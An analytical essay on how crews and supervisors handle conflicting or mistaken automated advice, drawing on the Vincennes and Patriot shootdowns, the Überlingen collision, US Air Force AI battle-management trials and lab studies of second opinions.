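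According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about 4474, and the control room told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's timeline does not include this exchange, but it shows that one operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Another operator later remembered the airliner descending at 445 knots, although the computer showed it climbing at about 380.

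The inquiry nevertheless concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred on the data link, because no two objects had shared the number 4131. This finding is compatible with the navy historians' account, in which the link worked correctly and a person used an outdated number. Investigators could not recover what the captain had called up on his console.

The Vincennes's computer dropped 4474 again by about 06:53:45, roughly when the main reports of a descent began. The old number could therefore explain why some people already thought the aircraft was descending when it was 20 to 25 miles away, but it less convincingly explains what the operator was shouting in the last 20 seconds.

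### How speed and range set the time available

A simple formula gives the length of the intervention window:

$$W = \frac{R_{first} - R_{last}}{v}$$

Here $R_{first}$ is the distance at the first usable warning, $R_{last}$ is the distance by which the crew must have decided, and $v$ is the speed at which the object approaches. Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles. Iranian aircraft could launch missiles from up to 13 miles, and his own missiles were less likely to hit at short range. The airliner was covering about 6 miles a minute when his adviser reported an F-14 at 32 miles, so

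$$W = \frac{32 - 10}{6} \approx 3.7 \text{ minutes}$$

This is almost exactly the three minutes and 40 seconds given in the inquiry. A missile flying three times as fast as the aircraft would have left only 73 seconds. The ship detected the aircraft as it left the runway 47 miles away, so a better radar would not have given the crew more time. The ship would have had to be further from the airport.

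Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was 11 miles away, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. The aircraft was covering 6 miles a minute, so waiting gave him another 90 seconds. An operator can read an altitude from a console in a few seconds, so the crew had time for the check that might have changed the decision.

The last safe distance also depends on what the object is. A crew must stop a fighter before it comes close enough to use its weapons, but they face no such deadline with an airliner. Mistaking an airliner for a fighter can therefore impose a false deadline that leaves the crew little time to correct the error.

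### The Tornado

Patriot's main task in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

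The Patriot software identified missiles by their flight profile and the absence of an IFF response. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have. As the Tornado began its descent towards the base, its flight profile met these criteria.

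The Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the Tornado's IFF and got no answer. The British inquiry concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Patriot could also have used simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft carried, but the battery had not loaded them.

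The crew also could not easily check with anyone else. The battery had no data link of its own. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

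The label also made the crew seem to have less time than they did. For example, a missile flying at 750 metres per second covers 45 kilometres in one minute, while a jet at 250 metres per second takes three. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the label had been right.

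The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire based on the computer's classification. US Central Command found that the crew had followed these rules and had fired in "perceived self-defense", as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. Central Command found no negligence. A press report in the AI Incident Database calls the crew inexperienced, but the British inquiry describes them as fully trained, though in recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

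### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In another incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes the attack as a response to the tracking. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The Patriot did not fire, but its mistaken tracking was still dangerous because the pilot had to react to it.

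On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024), one battery misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and alerted a coordination centre, which labelled the track hostile. A second battery then detected the jet and made the same mistake. The two reports together convinced the operators that the threat was real, and the command centre authorised the launch of two missiles.

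A human command had made the Patriot launch possible, as on the Vincennes. The people in the centre had received what looked like confirmation, but it came from a second battery with the same kind of equipment. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at the two batteries.

The time available is harder to reconstruct for the two American jets than for the Tornado, because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified and the public summary gives no timings for either jet.

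### When linked radars help

Linking a battery to a second source helps catch errors only if that source can be right when the first is wrong. A link to headquarters might have prevented the battery that shot down the Tornado from doing so, but the link between the two batteries and the coordination centre made the F/A-18's situation worse.

Suppose each of two radars mislabels one in 100 friendly aircraft. If their errors are independent, both mislabel the same aircraft once in 10,000 cases. If they use the same classification rules and both misclassify aircraft making a certain kind of descent, this happens almost once in 100 cases. A crew that sees only two matching labels cannot tell whether the radars' errors are independent.

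Headquarters could have given the battery that shot down the Tornado other evidence, such as flight plans or tracks from other radars. But if the battery had already sent headquarters its wrong label for the aircraft, the link could have spread that error by returning the label as part of the common picture. To prevent this, a network has to record where each label came from and show the supervisor when two reports share a source.

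Crews also need to share their conclusions, not only their measurements. The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and its radar also showed the airliner climbing. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that he took it for a civilian airliner but did not report this because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. Two of his crew also thought that it was a regular passenger flight and recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing them.

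### Did the crews trust the machine too much?

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) attributes the two shootdowns in large part to crews whom the army had trained to trust the machine. His publisher, the think tank CNAS (2017), describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

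The official findings support him on the training. The UK Ministry of Defence says that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The Defense Science Board agrees, and explains that this once made sense because nobody has time to examine each target in a heavy missile attack, and a crew that hesitates may lose the people it is protecting.

In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had classified 99.9% of those sorties correctly and mislabelled the rest as missiles, crews would have seen 41 false missiles and nine real ones. More than four out of five alarms would have been false.

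Other findings emphasise equipment problems. Central Command blamed the Tornado's misidentification on the failure of the aircraft's IFF, and the British inquiry concluded that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board lists the poor performance of this IFF system as the first shortfall. Many training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was puzzled that a lasting repair had never received enough support. The board lists the lack of a shared air picture second and Patriot's automatic operation third.

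*Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as two of its four cases, looks further back, to the way armed forces buy and develop their software. Several details fit this view. Long before either crew had to make a decision, developers had left altitude off the Vincennes's large screens and designed a side display that did not follow the selected aircraft. Patriot's classification criteria, also set in advance, were ones that a descending jet could meet.

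I would not call any one of these the main cause of the Tornado shootdown, because a working IFF, a good data link or a more patient crew would each probably have prevented it.

Equipment repairs should take priority where possible because they help every crew. But across tens of thousands of flights, some transponders will fail, so it still matters whether crews are willing to question the label.

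The main computer on the Vincennes had the aircraft's correct altitude and IFF code, but the captain's adviser trusted his colleagues and ignored the readout. The U.S. Department of Defense's inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on that computer alone. The case is therefore a poor example of crews trusting machines too much, and training this crew to be more sceptical of computers could have made things worse. They needed the habit of checking an important report against its source, whether a person or a machine.

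### What changed afterwards

The Vincennes inquiry found no negligence, and nobody faced disciplinary action. It recommended giving Aegis crews the option of showing altitude on the large screens, and looking for a way to make the side display follow the selected aircraft. It also asked for a review of IFF training and more research on stress in combat. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

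After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for repairing the encrypted IFF, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control, the last of which required new software, displays and training. Britain decided to check every aircraft's IFF by radio after take-off and to modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that it was carrying out its recommendations.

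It is difficult to tell how well such reforms work, because shootdowns of friendly aircraft are rare. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties. If nothing at all had improved, the chance of getting through another 10,000 similar sorties without a shootdown would still be

$$e^{-2 \times 10{,}000 / 41{,}000} \approx 61\%$$

A quiet campaign of that size would therefore be weak evidence of improvement. Exercises and simulations can produce far more difficult cases if they include many friendly aircraft, some with broken IFF.

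Some of the same problems recurred on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. The crew had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-ship missile, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone radioed them, "Stop shooting at us". Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the data link had repeatedly dropped out beforehand and that IFF responses did not always match the shared tracks. The crew did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

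The investigators judged this captain more harshly than the earlier investigators had judged Rogers. Task & Purpose reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* says that they also criticised the cruiser's lack of joint training with the rest of its strike group. Even with better displays, crews evidently still needed to know when their identification equipment was unreliable, though this one case does not show that the reforms after 1988 failed.

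On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. The defence publisher Janes reported that all six crew members ejected safely. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* reports that most observers suspected a Patriot battery, while anonymous sources cited by the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. Both governments were still investigating at the time, so the incident was not yet evidence for or against the changes to Patriot.

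## Two systems giving opposite orders: the Überlingen collision

Before the mid-air collision near Überlingen, a town in southern Germany, one crew received opposite orders from an air traffic controller and an onboard computer. Either order could have prevented the collision. The crews on the Vincennes and at the Patriot batteries acted on wrong identifications. In the Überlingen case, nobody confused one aircraft with another, as people on the Vincennes may have done because of a reassigned track number.

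On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing was flying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the events to the second from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

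### One controller at two workstations

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the Swiss centre in Zurich. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, a practice management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. His colleague had to cover two adjacent workstations with separate radio frequencies and differently scaled radar screens. He spoke to the Boeing and the Tupolev from one and guided a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen airport from the other.

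Technicians were working on the centre's computers that night and had switched the radar to a fallback mode. This removed a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was missing. The technicians had also disconnected the main telephones, and the backup line had a fault, so he lost time trying to call Friedrichshafen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own system at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to phone Zurich but never got through.

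The BFU thinks that one controller could generally have handled these three aircraft safely. But the controller had to handle the Airbus at one desk and the other two aircraft at another at the same time. He needed to order a descent by 21:33:49 to keep the Boeing and the Tupolev the required distance apart, but he gave the order one minute later.

### The last 50 seconds

Each aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems imminent, orders them to climb or descend.

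| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | As he finishes, TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible alarm goes off in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his order |
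| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's pilots had already begun to descend when TCAS ordered them to climb. A copilot who had no duties on this flight said, "It says climb". The captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked whether they should descend, but the controller interrupted the discussion with a second order, which the captain acknowledged immediately.

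The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. The captain seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky. Eight seconds before the collision, the copilot again pointed out the order to climb, without success.

On the Boeing, the copilot had just left his seat for the lavatory. The captain followed the TCAS order by himself, and the crew reported the descent 23 seconds later, when the radio frequency became free. The controller did not hear the report. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew was calling him on the other frequency.

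### How the two computers coordinated

TCAS works without ground equipment. Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, direction and altitude. Every second, it recalculates the time until the aircraft are closest to each other. At the altitude of this flight, it issues a warning when about 48 seconds remain and an order when about 35 seconds remain.

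The two units coordinate by radio, so that if one orders a climb, the other orders a descent. TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, and the opposite orders would have made their flight paths cross. The controller probably chose the Tupolev to descend because Zurich's planning strip for the flight already showed a later descent to 35,000 feet. If the Tupolev had been the slightly lower aircraft, TCAS would probably have given it the same order as the controller.

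Pilots have five seconds to react to the first order and should then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 36 seconds left, each aircraft could therefore have moved by up to

$$(36 - 5) \times 25 = 775 \text{ feet}$$

This would have put the aircraft roughly 1,500 feet apart, or slightly less because they would have needed time to reach that speed. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed that they would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed TCAS.

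The controller's order would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev descended by about 1,100 feet before the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing. But the Boeing was following TCAS and descended by about the same amount.

TCAS could not correct this in time. The Boeing's unit calculated that the danger persisted and ordered a faster descent, which brought the Boeing closer to the Tupolev's altitude. The software could reverse its orders only under certain conditions, such as an altitude difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. Engineers had developed a change to these rules before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's simulation, the change would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed order.

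The controller could not see the TCAS orders. The system's function for sending them to the ground was not yet in operation, so he depended on the crews to tell him by radio. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned altitude, which was within the normal tolerance. The next picture, which showed the descent, came eight seconds before the collision.

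This left the controller almost no time to intervene. Once the evidence reached his screen, he would have had to notice it, work out what was happening and get a new order to one of the crews, who would then have had to move a large aircraft. Listening to the Boeing's report would have given him only five more seconds.

### Why the Tupolev's crew followed the controller

The BFU suggests several reasons for the captain's decision. He probably trusted air traffic control to solve the problem and may have had reservations about TCAS. He may not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite order. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator, and the airline said that its pilots had never experienced a TCAS incident.

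It also mattered that the controller spoke first. His instruction came as a relief to a crew that had been watching the other aircraft approach for more than a minute. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not already told them to descend. When he repeated the instruction, he seemed to confirm that their choice was right, although he did not know that TCAS had ordered them to climb.

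The written rules did not settle whether the crew should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The manual clearly gave terrain warnings priority over TCAS, but there was no equally clear rule for a conflict between TCAS and a controller.

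International rules were inconsistent too. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) required pilots in one document to avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS order, but in another left the choice to their best judgement. The BFU counts the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS order as an immediate cause of the accident, alongside the controller's late instruction. It also lists the contradictory rules as an underlying cause. That seems fair, because the question had been unresolved in the manuals for years and the captain had less than a minute to decide it.

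### When correct alarms disagree

Four years before the collision, Kuchar's *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (1998) described how one system might command a climb while another commands a descent. Researchers call such disagreements dissonance. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Song (2002) identifies differences in the systems' logic and errors in their sensors as two major causes.

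A difference in logic can produce dissonance even if all the measurements are perfect. For example, suppose that one alarm goes off 35 seconds before a predicted collision and another goes off when two aircraft are 6.5 nautical miles apart. These are close to the thresholds for the TCAS order and the audible alarm in Zurich. If the distance between the aircraft shrinks by $v$ miles per second, the distance alarm goes off

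$$t = \frac{6.5}{v}$$

seconds before the collision. The result depends on how fast they approach each other:

| Closing speed | Time alarm | Distance alarm | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 35 seconds before | 78 seconds before | Distance, by 43 seconds |
| 669 knots | 35 seconds before | 35 seconds before | Both together |
| 900 knots | 35 seconds before | 26 seconds before | Time, by 9 seconds |

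A person who hears only one alarm might conclude that the other is broken or that the first is false, although both are working correctly. At Überlingen, the aircraft approached each other at about 710 knots. At that speed, the formula gives 33 seconds for the distance alarm, and the actual alarm went off 32 seconds before the collision.

Sensor errors can shift these times further. If the radar places the aircraft half a mile too far apart, the distance alarm at 900 knots comes another two seconds later. Systems can also have different time horizons. A controller normally plans minutes ahead to keep aircraft several miles apart, while TCAS deals only with the last minute and tries to prevent a collision.

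Many disagreements are harmless. In the example with 300 knots, the distance alarm just gives people an early warning. Song therefore also looks for what she calls "dangerous dissonance space", the situations from which a disagreement can lead to disaster. Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, warn that conflicting information will become more likely as automated alarms spread.

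A person's own judgement can also conflict with an alarm. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes a simulator study of this conflict during landings on closely spaced parallel runways. Participants agreed with automatic alerts significantly more often when the display was consistent with the alarm's logic. A project summary with the same title reports that 45 people completed 45 runs each, and that pilots in earlier experiments preferred different alert criteria from those the system used.

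The Tupolev's display offered the crew little help of this kind. It showed the Boeing at the same altitude, so climbing and descending must have looked equally reasonable. The Tupolev's TCAS computer had stored the Boeing's order to descend, but the display did not show it.

### Deciding in advance who has priority

The simplest remedy is a fixed rule about which system to follow. In October 2002, three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller orders something else. ICAO later adopted this rule, with an exception for when following TCAS would endanger the aircraft.

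Following TCAS over the controller makes sense because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft and has newer data. The BFU argues that once TCAS has issued an order, the pilot has no better basis for a decision. A rule also saves the time a discussion would take.

One drawback of this rule is that people must follow the preferred system even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. For example, TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder and might send a crew towards one. The rule also has to apply to everyone. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, which was worse than if both had ignored TCAS. Airlines therefore have to train crews to respond correctly under stress, which requires suitable simulators.

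### Showing people the other advice

A controller who could see TCAS orders would know when to stop giving instructions. The BFU recommended in 2004 that ICAO start developing a way to send these orders to the ground automatically. Controllers would then receive them even when the crew was too busy to report them or the radio frequency was occupied.

At Überlingen, the orders might still have reached the controller very late. If they had appeared with the regular radar picture, he could have seen them at 21:35:00 at the earliest, leaving him three seconds to notice and understand them before he repeated his instruction. A separate, faster signal would have helped more, but it would also have added another alarm to a room where people had already missed one.

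Displays could also show pilots the order TCAS had given the other crew. If the Tupolev's display had shown "other aircraft descending on TCAS order", the captain might have realised that his own descent was dangerous. But more information also gives people more to discuss, and the BFU warns that trying to clarify the situation after a TCAS order could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre.

### Merging the advice or dividing the work

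Engineers could also combine the systems so that the person receives only one instruction. Kuchar writes that a single integrated system would be ideal, but that adding an independent system can make certification and training easier. Independent systems also provide a backup, since one may detect a danger that the other misses. Merging them could remove this backup and hide disagreements that a person should know about.

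Kuchar describes several ways to reduce conflicts between two systems while keeping both. One system could provide only information while the other gives commands. Designers could also switch one off during certain phases of flight, or assign each nearby aircraft to only one system. Assigning aircraft this way makes handovers difficult, because one system might raise an alarm just before passing an aircraft to the other, which detects no danger. Pilots may also have to keep track of which system is monitoring which aircraft.

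Designers could also make the newer system plan around the older one. Song applied her method to TCAS and a proposed system for resolving conflicts earlier in flight, and worked out which manoeuvres the new system could recommend without later contradicting TCAS. This works best when the designers know both systems' rules, which is less likely if the systems come from competing manufacturers or different countries.

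### Why weapons are a harder case

TCAS and the controller had the same goal of keeping the aircraft apart, but two targeting systems may have different goals, such as protecting a base and avoiding friendly aircraft. Climbing in response to a false TCAS alarm is also usually harmless, whereas firing a missile in response to a false alarm can kill people. Holding fire can also be dangerous, because the alarm may be real.

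Suppose that each of two targeting systems recognises 95% of enemy missiles and mistakes 2% of friendly aircraft for missiles, and that their errors are independent. The commander can allow fire when either system recommends it or only when both do:

| Rule | Enemy missiles missed | Friendly aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Fire if either recommends it | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Fire only if both recommend it | 9.75% | 0.04% |

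The second rule protects friendly aircraft about a hundred times better but misses 39 times as many missiles. Which rule is better depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air and how much harm each error would do. A priority rule for weapons may therefore have to change during a battle, and people have to know which version applies. An enemy who learns the rule can exploit it, for example by imitating a friendly aircraft to trigger an automatic "hold".

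A supervisor can also end up in the Zurich controller's position even if nothing has been misidentified. Suppose a missile battery and a gun divide two incoming missiles between them over their data link, with the battery assigned the one on the left and the gun the one on the right. The supervisor does not see this plan and orders the battery to fire at the missile on the right. If the gun keeps to the plan, both weapons fire at the same missile and the other gets through. The supervisor's order would have been reasonable if the gun had been doing nothing, just as the controller's order would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level.

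Showing the supervisor the agreed plan would help if the supervisor has time to read it. The network could also treat the supervisor's order as a new condition and assign the gun to the missile on the left. This would include the supervisor in the exchange, but it requires a working link and enough time for the machines to change their plan.

Copying aviation's priority rule would be riskier. Pilots now follow TCAS over the controller, but they still fly the aircraft and can refuse an order that would endanger it. If a gun's computer had priority over its supervisor, the supervisor's veto would have no effect. Giving the veto absolute priority would avoid this, but then a supervisor with outdated information could stop the gun from shooting down a real missile.

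## Choosing among machine-written plans: Air Force trials and laboratory tests

Since 2025, the US Air Force has been testing software for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The software can give an officer hundreds of options for a single target. The Air Force calls these trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and that each DASH trial concentrates on one. Software companies and a team of military programmers spend two weeks in Las Vegas writing tools for that decision, while crews test them in simulated battles.

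### Five trials

The first trial, in April 2025, was about which actions are possible, permissible and desirable toward an object, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reports that crews with the tools decided seven times faster and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as people.

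In July 2025, six companies and one military team wrote tools that choose the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools produced options in under ten seconds, and produced 30 times as many as crews working without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

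The third trial, that September, covered whole plans of attack, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically needed 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

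The Air Force combined all three tasks in May 2026. Seven teams took part again, and each simulation linked tools from three of them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* (Henley, 2026), one captain says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could complete five or six with the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reports that analysis of the data was still under way.

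In July 2026, competing companies tested their tools on shared government software with a crew led by a member of the Space Force. Henley's release, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, gives no figures for speed or errors.

The published figures for July 2025 are inconsistent. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative to the group that leads the trials, says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes. That would make the software about 120 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the group, told DefenseScoop it was 16 times faster. Claude also says the software produced ten options and people produced three, which is far from 30 times as many. The two officials may have been counting different steps or describing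 different tools.

The comparisons have weaknesses. In the first trial, crews always worked without the tools before working with them, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The September figures compare the best tool with typical human performance. But neither weakness can fully explain a cut from 19 minutes to less than one.

### Plans that would not work

Claude told The War Zone that the software's options in July 2025 "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud that would block its view. He expects people will have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

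One company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time, although a single change to its algorithm would have raised the figure to more than 90%. A captain who took part told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He thought the Air Force could help by organising its data better.

Software with an error rate similar to people's also produces more invalid plans, because it produces far more plans overall. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are invalid, and the supervisor doesn't know which.

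By September 2025, the best tool was doing much better. But the simulation did not fully include weather, and staff added events such as airfield closures by hand, so the 97% is not evidence that the tools had learned to deal with clouds. Henley also quotes a lieutenant who called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and considered them a good starting point. That may be fine for a planner with half an hour to improve a draft, but a supervisor with a countdown may have to accept or reject it as it is.

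### Where the saved time goes

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then commander of the squadron that hosts the trials, told SIGNAL Media that the number of available decisions is great and that this "happens faster and faster". Somebody still has to compare them. If the software takes $t_g$ seconds to generate the options and the supervisor takes $t_c$ seconds to check each of $n$ options, the total is

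$$T = t_g + n \times t_c$$

Suppose that checking an option takes one minute. With Claude's figures, the software produces ten options in eight seconds, and the supervisor finishes checking them after

$$8 + 10 \times 60 = 608 \text{ seconds}$$

or about ten minutes. People took 16 minutes to write their own plans, so the whole process is now about 1.6 times faster, not 120 times. If the supervisor checks only the top three options, the total falls to 188 seconds, about a fifth of the original time.

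Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. A supervisor who solves all 20 in an hour has three minutes for each problem, or 0.6 seconds per solution, which is too little time for anyone to check one.

The tools therefore rank their options, and many also explain the ranking. Ranking makes the list manageable, but it also means the software has made most of the decision before the supervisor looks at the options. The supervisor will probably never see the best plan if the software ranks it 40th.

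Some options are also hard to judge because they involve unfamiliar equipment. The July 2025 scenario included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. A sergeant told DefenseScoop that the tools made him think of options he would otherwise have missed, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Someone in his position may take longer to check such a plan than to write one using aircraft he knows.

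In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check each other's work. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches such decisions. Some of the time saved may therefore come from leaving out these checks.

### When tools from different suppliers disagree

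The Air Force's accounts do not describe an officer choosing between different tools' plans for the same target. But officers will probably face this choice if armed forces use several tools side by side.

One reason is that the tools may process the same information differently. Companies in the July 2025 trial struggled to combine data from various sources into one set, and one company told DefenseScoop that each team had handled this in its own way. If one tool misses a message that a fighter is low on fuel, it may rank that fighter first, while another tool rules the fighter out.

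The tools also rank their options by the commander's intent, which is open to interpretation. One company's software might put speed first and recommend the nearest fighter, while another's might put pilot safety first and recommend a missile from a destroyer.

Linking the tools in sequence, as in May 2026, avoids some of these conflicts. The first tool decides what to do about a target, the second picks a weapon and the third adds the supporting aircraft. But a mistake by the first tool can spoil everything that follows. If each tool gets its own step right 90% of the time, the complete plan is right only

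$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 73\%$$

of the time, unless a later tool or a person catches the error. The crews also saw the same interface whichever company's software was running, according to Henley. This makes the tools easier to learn, but the supervisor might not notice that the second tool is from a company whose recommendations have been poor all week.

### Experiments with a second opinion

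Laboratory researchers have studied people's reactions to conflicting advice more closely than the Air Force has, but with harmless tasks. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They received advice from an AI model that was 75% accurate on these reviews, and some also saw a second opinion.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion came from another worker. Second opinions made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong advice (over-reliance) but more likely to reject its correct advice (under-reliance). Accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer to decide when the second opinion often contradicted the AI.

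Lu and colleagues' statistical model implies these chances that a typical participant would accept the AI's answer, when the second opinion came from workers who usually agreed with the AI:

| | No second opinion | Second opinion agrees | Second opinion disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 87% | 83% | 67% |
| AI is wrong | 79% | 71% | 55% |

Disagreement made people 20 percentage points less likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right and 24 points less likely when it was wrong. This means they became more suspicious but hardly better at telling good advice from bad.

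In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues told 516 people that the second opinions came from another AI, and the results were similar. The opinions were actually drawn from the same human answers as before, so the experiment tested the effect of the label, not the kinds of mistakes that two AI models make. In two of the four groups that received second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them.

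In a third experiment, 336 people could request second opinions. Those who did so at least once accepted the AI's wrong advice less often without rejecting its correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

The median participant in the first experiment spent 176 seconds on all 20 reviews, or less than nine seconds on each. Each review was nearly 300 words long, so this was too little time to read it properly. The results may therefore apply more to people who skim than to people who study the evidence. A hurried supervisor also has to skim, though for a different reason.

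### Two real AI advisers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and could change its own answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of their two AI answers would have made them right 77.6% of the time. Across all decisions, the teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time and failed to adopt an available correct answer 3.9% of the time.

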